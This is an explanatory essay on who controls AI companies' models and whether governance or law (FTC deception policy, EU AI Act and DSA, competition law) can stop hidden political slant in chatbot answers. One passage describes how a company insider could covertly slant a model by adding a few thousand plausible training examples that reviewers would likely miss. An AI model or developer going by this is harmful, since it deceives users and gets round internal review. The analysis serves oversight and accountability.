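The trustees choose their own successors, but they must give advance notice to a board committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. She can because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring such committees to be independent.

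Outsiders have also had trouble learning the trust's rules. In October, shortly before the share offering, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before its stock market debut") described the trust as having enormous influence and undisclosed terms. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This power protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but it also makes their independence depend on people they are supposed to restrain.

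Anthropic's trust can't order a change to Claude's answers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company gave the trust no role in daily management or strategy. Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about a few major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but no known rule requires it to tell them about a new system prompt.

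### What suppliers and investors can demand

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. The shares that seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought for $26 billion alongside the public offering also carry no vote on these matters. Ordinary investors can vote, but Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any decision.

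Companies that sell chips and computing power get more leverage from their contracts. Zinner describes terms that set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay rent on equipment. Google had promised another $10 billion on certain conditions, and the chipmaker AMD had promised up to $2.5 billion as Anthropic takes delivery of AMD's chips. None of these terms is known to give anyone a say in Claude's answers, and there is no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

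Anthropic can also resist such pressure better than it could before the offering. It expected to keep about $117 billion, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. So it could probably manage for a year without its suppliers' financing, but it would still need their computers.

A large partner can also influence a company without using a contract. Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no vote, warned the White House about Fable 5's safeguards before the government's order against the model in June. That warning helped bring about a bigger change to Anthropic's products than any shareholder resolution has.

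### The weekend OpenAI's board used its power

On November 17, 2023, in the best-known attempt to remove the head of an AI company, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. TIME explains that the board could do this because OpenAI's unusual structure, which Altman had helped design, gave directors no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Sam Altman returned to OpenAI four days after its board removed him, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no vote on reinstating Altman, but it could have made his removal ruinous for OpenAI by hiring the staff.

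OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, but he returned after employees rallied around him. The case is weak evidence about how a board would fare if it acted against political slant. The directors gave staff very little explanation, and an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Employees might not have rallied around a chief executive whom the board had caught secretly changing ChatGPT's answers about an election.

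In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a public purpose. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). The next month two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined its boards (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The Foundation can still replace the company's directors, but firing a popular chief executive would now put far more money at risk, and most of the people deciding would also be responsible for the company's finances.

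Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable test. It did not gain the right to elect four directors until February 2026, and there is no public record of it removing a director or overruling the founders.

### Who approves a change to the model

A board usually meets a few times a year, while an engineer can change a system prompt in minutes. The rules on who may make such a change and who must approve it therefore matter more for a model's slant than the rules for electing directors, but they are much harder to find. None of the six suppliers is known to publish a full list of the people who can change its prompts, filters or training targets, or of the approvals they need.

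In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it wants outsiders to be able to trust these mechanisms. The constitution doesn't explain how they work.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) concluded that governance of the most advanced models AI companies use internally seemed to be absent. They proposed that companies limit who can use each model, appoint a team to monitor its use, and have a separate board oversee the decisions. A company could apply the same arrangement to the instructions it gives its models on political topics. One group would write a change, another would check it for slant, and neither could release it alone.

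Requiring more approvals makes it harder to keep a slant secret. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of telling an outsider within a year, independently of the others. The chance that a secret known to *k* people survives the year is then

chance of secrecy = 0.95^*k*

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

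The 5% is invented, and people may stay quiet because their colleagues do, or because they own stock that would lose value. But the calculation shows why it is so dangerous to let one employee make a change alone. It also shows that the chance of someone speaking up could fall as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would need to know.

Staff could probably spot a crude instruction in a system prompt, because many engineers may be able to read the prompt. A training change is easier to disguise. Someone who wanted a model to favor lower taxes could add a few thousand reasonable-looking sample answers to its training data, and a reviewer who checked ten of them might see nothing wrong.

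Even a good approval process mainly stops employees who act without permission. It does little against an owner who can dismiss the reviewers. xAI promised stricter checks in May 2025, but Musk still got the changes he wanted that July. The staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that employees can restrain a company's head more effectively than directors can, but only if they know what is happening and object to it.

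### What the companies promise about politics and power

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set similar default rules for political questions. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and wants Claude to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself unless an operator has changed that default. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and never to steer users toward an agenda of their own.

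The Model Spec and the constitution differ more on persuasion and power. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not content designed to manipulate particular people or groups. A campaign against rent control could get a newspaper column, but not messages that exploit the fears of elderly widows in one district. The January constitution put more weight on seizures of power and required Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asked.

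That last promise is meant to make the model a check on its owner, much as soldiers can refuse an illegal order. This check could stop an executive who only typed a request into Claude. It would be much weaker against one who could have the model retrained first, so it depends on the approval rules that Anthropic hasn't described.

The other suppliers have made less detailed commitments. xAI's published prompts, for example, show Grok's current instructions but don't limit how the company may change them. It is even harder to hold company leaders to their broader statements. When OpenAI filed for its share offering, Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

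### Which promises anyone can enforce

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trust or foundation elects most directors | That body, in court if necessary | It may be reluctant to act |
| Directors weigh the public interest as well as profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Courts give directors wide discretion |
| OpenAI's Foundation stays in control | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | They have to choose to act |
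| Share-offering documents are accurate | Securities regulators and investors | The rules protect investors, not users |
| The model follows its published behavior document | Usually nobody directly | The company can rewrite the document |

Going public has made one of these promises easier to enforce. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. The people suing must own at least 2% of a private company's shares, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Directors are protected if they were well informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that some sensible person would approve. Users who got slanted answers can't sue under this law unless they own that much stock.

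A company can also give up its public mission. xAI started as a public benefit corporation. Fan and Nguyen trace this structure, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to concerns about AI safety. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, and its users had no say in the decision.

Government officials have had more success with OpenAI. To reorganize in 2025, the company needed an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and one condition was that the Foundation add a director who wasn't on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* fairly calls this the bare minimum, but an outside authority set a requirement and the company met it. The drawback is that elected officials gain leverage over a company whose chatbot answers questions about elections.

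The companies' own assessments give outsiders little help. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers five goals, including that AI strengthens democracy, and ends with a commentary from the trust, but Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress. Six companies agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could be more useful if they are allowed to see who ordered a change to a model as well as what the model does.

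## Whether law can hold suppliers to account without giving governments control of the answers

Users can't enforce most of what AI companies promise about their models, so the job may fall to governments. But officials who can punish slanted answers may also get to decide which answers are slanted. Laws differ in how much of this power they give officials. Some control what a model may say, while others require suppliers to tell users how they shape answers, let inspectors examine their systems, or avoid shutting out competitors.

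### Dictating content

China sets political rules for every public chatbot on the mainland. Democracies have mostly applied political rules only to broadcasters. Britain's regulator Ofcom, for example, requires television news to treat political disputes with "due impartiality". The US Supreme Court allowed a similar rule for broadcasters in 1969 because frequencies were scarce, but five years later it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. Chatbots don't use scarce frequencies, so American courts would probably treat them more like newspapers.

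The US government has more freedom over the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits agencies to language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order describes some ideas as objectionable, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also lets suppliers meet the neutrality standard by disclosing their system prompts. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write both standards into their contracts and collect documents about each model. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for shutting the system down.

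Even opponents of the administration's AI policy accept that this may well be legal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for free expression online, note that a government can generally choose which speech it pays for.

The order's main weakness is that its list of objectionable ideas comes from one side of American politics. The order could also affect people who never use a government chatbot. A supplier can comply by giving federal customers a separate system prompt, but if it retrains the model instead, everyone who uses that model gets the changed answers.

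### Treating hidden slant as deception

A second order, from December 2025, went further and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The agency responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed policy statement, announced after a 2-0 vote (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Since 1984 the agency has asked whether a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and whether this mattered to the consumer's decision. AI companies advertise their products as accurate, and the FTC's statement quotes Anthropic calling Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calling Grok "truth-seeking". The FTC reasons that consumers rely on such claims, and that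 a company therefore deceives them if it secretly trains a model to put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy.

To support the point about reliance, the agency cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check AI answers any further. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the figure comes from a Forbes column that cited Anthropic research. That is weak evidence for a national policy, though the experiments on slanted assistance also suggest that many people don't notice a slant.

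Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception under the proposal. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, whether a company does it for its own politics, under public pressure or to avoid liability under a state law. A company can still steer its model if it clearly tells users it is doing so. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be.

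The proposal singles out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC thinks companies might distort accurate results to avoid liability under it, and argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive people. But the revised Colorado law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers only systems intended to help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing, so it has little to do with what a chatbot tells voters.

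#### The case against the proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing first that it violates freedom of speech. Developers make choices at every stage of building a model, so no unaltered, purely factual version exists for the FTC to use as a standard. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange posts, and that government may not correct the balance of private speech. The groups compare the policy to an agency ordering any newspaper that put ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editing or print a permanent warning.

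They don't think the disclosure option solves this. The government can make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. But a notice that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy would be a confession in terms the government chose.

The second objection is that Congress never gave the FTC this power. A policy statement only describes how an agency reads the law. The groups point to the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a policy statement on internet access in 2005 and later tried to enforce it against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any duty that Congress had assigned. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

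The FTC has lost a similar fight before. In 1978 it proposed limits on television ads for sugary foods aimed at children, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

The third objection is that the statement invites jawboning. An investigation is expensive, so a company may change its model to avoid one even if the FTC would lose in court. According to the statement, "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and the groups expect the FTC to draw it according to politics. Grok has brought up "white genocide", praised Hitler and, after another update, praised Musk unrealistically, yet the groups say the FTC has never investigated its developer, xAI. Soon after the Hitler episode, the Defense Department gave xAI a $200 million contract. Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left,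 woke company", lost its government business.

A state official has already used the deception theory in a way that supports this worry. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting such rankings as fact, although they are plainly opinions.

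#### The best reply

Supporters can answer that a law against deception doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are right. Suppose a supplier advertises its chatbot as neutral but secretly instructs it to favor one party. A court could compare the advertisement with the instruction without deciding which party deserves to win, and the supplier could keep the slant if it stopped hiding it. The three groups accept part of this, writing that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs its product to do something other than what it claims.

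The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a security think tank, makes a similar argument about sources in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It supports the proposal but wants it to cover foreign propaganda too. Under its plan, chatbots would disclose when an answer relies heavily on state-controlled media from a hostile country, much as influencers have to disclose who pays them. Suppliers could still cite those sources, and nobody would have to judge whether the articles were true. But the rule would depend on a decision about which countries are hostile, and FDD's examples of governments that try to influence AI models include Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States.

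I think the reply works for cases like the hidden instruction in February 2025 that kept Grok from using sources critical of Musk and Trump. A regulator would only need to compare the instruction with xAI's promise of a truth-seeking chatbot. The reply works badly for the implied promise, which the FTC also relies on, that a model aims for the best possible output. Nobody can prove that a supplier broke that promise on abortion or taxes without deciding what the best answer would have been. A statement limited to explicit claims and documented instructions would lose little and be much harder to abuse.

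The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still officially listed as a proposal at the end of August, with no effective date, and no final version appears to have followed. Even if it were final, the penalties would be weak, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to stop and fine it if it disobeys.

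#### Publishing the system prompt

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law requiring suppliers to publish their system prompts might survive a court challenge. The text already exists, so a supplier wouldn't have to describe its own values or take a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They also suggest standard fact sheets about models, but think tests of model behavior are not yet reliable enough for the law to require the scores.

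A published prompt shows only the slant that someone wrote into it. A supplier that had to publish its prompt could add the slant during post-training instead, and the published prompt would then look more reassuring than it should.

### Opening systems to inspection

The United States has no general law that lets outsiders examine how a supplier shapes political answers. It does have voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

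The companies will therefore hire auditors about a month before they have to know the standards. The accord concerns safety, and whether the auditors will look at political instructions may depend on those standards and on each company's contract with its auditor. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face only bad publicity and an annoyed administration. Angering the administration is a real threat, as Anthropic has experienced, but it protects the public only if the administration wants neutral answers.

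#### What EU law requires

The European Union has gone further, with two laws. One, the AI Act, covers the models themselves. Since August 2, 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to keep records of how they trained and tested them. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations carry "systemic risk", so their suppliers must also look for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. By early December, the European Commission's AI Office had been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models for only four months, since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

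The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

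Researchers still have trouble getting access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has dropped its voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would arrange data access. Researchers have been able to apply for confidential data under the DSA since October 2025, but a national regulator can take up to 80 working days to decide on an application.

It is also unclear how well the DSA fits chatbots, because lawmakers wrote it for services that carry other people's content and chatbots write their own. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* points out that a platform can take down an existing post, but a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so the supplier has to prevent bad answers as well as react to them.

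OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The strictest duties begin only after the European Commission formally designates a service as very large, and at the start of 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. Grok differs because it is built into X, which the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes very seriously sexual deepfakes of minors* reports that the Commission had contacted X about Grok's antisemitic answers before sexualized images of women and children caused a new outcry. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's risks under the DSA.

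#### Why slanted editing falls between the two laws

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI models shift the stance of posts they edit. They looked at each duty that might apply and concluded that such editing is legal in the EU.

Under the AI Act, suppliers must document their tests, but it isn't clear that they have to test for slant or tell anyone what they find. The Act's examples of systemic risk include illegal, false and discriminatory content, but a post that an AI tool makes slightly friendlier to gun control is none of these. The Act also puts strict duties on AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting, but a tool for polishing posts isn't intended for that.

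The labeling rules don't help much either. The Act requires labels on realistic fake images, audio and video. For text, the duty covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule usually doesn't cover a post that an ordinary user has edited. Even where a label is required, readers learn only that AI produced the text, not which way it leans. A much more specific warning hardly affected the shoppers who chose books with a chatbot's help.

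The DSA comes closer, because its list of systemic risks includes harm to public debate and elections. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count slanted editing as such a risk without proof that it changes opinions or votes in real life. Platforms hold most of the data that could provide this proof, so researchers may need access to the data before they can show the risk that would justify their access.

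*Collective societal risks*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, describes a more general version of the problem. EU product rules mostly address harm to a product's users. The paper says they are poorly suited to harm that builds up from many small, lawful influences. Edits to many people's posts could add up to such harm even if no single edit injures the post's author.

Deliberate slant is probably easier to regulate than Tsirtsis and colleagues' analysis of editing suggests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that suppliers of the most advanced models should assess. The term refers to attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary,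 but it gives the AI Office a reason to ask suppliers about political steering.

### Limiting market power

Competition law interferes least with AI models' answers, because a regulator can stop a company from shutting out rivals without judging what any chatbot says.

The clearest example in the EU is the European Commission's investigation of Meta, opened in December 2025, for keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. The Commission sent formal objections in February 2026, and Meta then let rivals in for a fee. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* reports that the Commission considered the fee practically identical to the ban. The Commission is also investigating whether Google unfairly uses publishers' work in its AI summaries without proper payment or a way to refuse. Open Markets Institute's *The European Commission Launches Aggressive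 Enforcement Actions to Protect AI Competition* calls that case crucial for democratic access to information, though the institute campaigns against monopolies and would be expected to approve.

A US federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Google could no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The government had filed the lawsuit in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Big competition cases typically take this long, and by the time a court acts, users may have formed habits that are hard to break.

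Even a quick, successful competition case would only protect people's ability to switch suppliers, which helps little if rival models share a slant. Competition law also generally allows a company any degree of bias, as long as it doesn't gain or keep its market power unfairly.

#### When rivals work together on safety

Competition law can also hinder other protections, because it bans many agreements between competitors and safety sometimes requires such agreements. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's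 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

The conflict seems manageable for political slant. Suppliers could share test questions, pay for a common audit or agree to keep old versions of their prompts without limiting competition much. An agreement on how chatbots should answer questions about immigration would be far worse, because it would remove the differences between suppliers that protect the public. Regulators could approve cooperation on testing, audits and record-keeping but forbid agreements on answers.

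### Four weeks before a referendum

Suppose voters will decide in four weeks whether to put a special tax on data centers, and an AI supplier that would have to pay it adds two sentences to its chatbot's system prompt. The chatbot now mentions lost jobs early in its answers and leaves out the effect of data centers on electricity bills unless someone asks. Everything it says is true, and the company still advertises it as objective.

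In the United States, the company has a constitutional right to campaign against the tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept corporations from spending to influence referendums, so a law that banned the company from taking a side would probably fail. States can make companies report what they spend on such campaigns, but two sentences in a prompt cost almost nothing, and these laws probably wouldn't count them as spending. The company's wrongdoing was to hide its campaign inside a product that it sells as objective.

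The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems meant to influence a referendum, and these seem to cover this chatbot. But the Act generally defines a system's intended purpose by what the supplier says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a supplier with a secret purpose won't have stated it there. The duties may also not apply in time, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. The Act already bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a slightly one-sided answer about a tax might not meet that test.

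The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Tool | Who could find out | Who could act | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | The FTC or a state attorney general, by demanding records; an employee who leaks the prompt | The FTC, a state attorney general or a court | Usually months or years; perhaps weeks with a leaked prompt |
| A law requiring published prompts (proposed) | Anyone who reads the prompt | Journalists, users and the campaign for the tax | Hours or days |
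| Auditors under the White House accord | The auditor, if its contract covers political instructions | The supplier | At the next audit, in 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, by demanding documents | The AI Office | Months |
| EU Digital Services Act, if it covers the chatbot | The European Commission, yearly auditors or approved researchers | The European Commission | Days for an order to keep records; months for most other steps |
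| Competition law | Nobody, since it doesn't look for slant | Nobody, since slant isn't an offense | Too late for this vote |
| A rule requiring balanced answers | A regulator, or a campaign that complains | The regulator | Days |

Approved researchers would almost certainly be too late. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and the vote is four weeks away. The European Commission can move faster when it suspects interference in an election. In late 2024, a little-known candidate won the first round of Romania's presidential election with the help of TikTok videos. Within two weeks the Commission ordered TikTok to keep its records, and less than two weeks later it opened a formal investigation. By then Romania's constitutional court had already annulled the vote, and annulling an election does serious harm of its own.

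The two fastest tools have different risks. A regulator with the power to require balanced answers could order the company to mention electricity bills, but in the next campaign a government could use the same power to soften criticism of its own tax plan. A public prompt would let the company's opponents expose the slant without giving any official a say in the answers. It would fail if the company had put the slant in the weights or published a false prompt.

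Since most tools would act after the vote, their main value is in discouraging companies from trying. A company that cares only about money would compare what it stands to gain with

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × size of the penalty

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €3 billion for a supplier with €50 billion in revenue. If the supplier has a 2% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is €60 million, which might be less than the tax. Raising the chance to 20% raises the expected penalty to €600 million. If the chance stayed at 2%, lawmakers would have to raise the maximum fine to 60% of revenue to get the same result. In the United States, a first violation of Section 5 normally carries no fine, so the company would mostly fear losing its reputation.

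Better inspection can do more than bigger fines to hold suppliers to account. A law requiring suppliers to keep tamper-proof logs of changes to their models for several years would cost little, and investigators could use the records long after a vote. Lawmakers could let courts, independent researchers and regulators from more than one jurisdiction see the records too, to keep a government from using them as a pretext to punish its critics.
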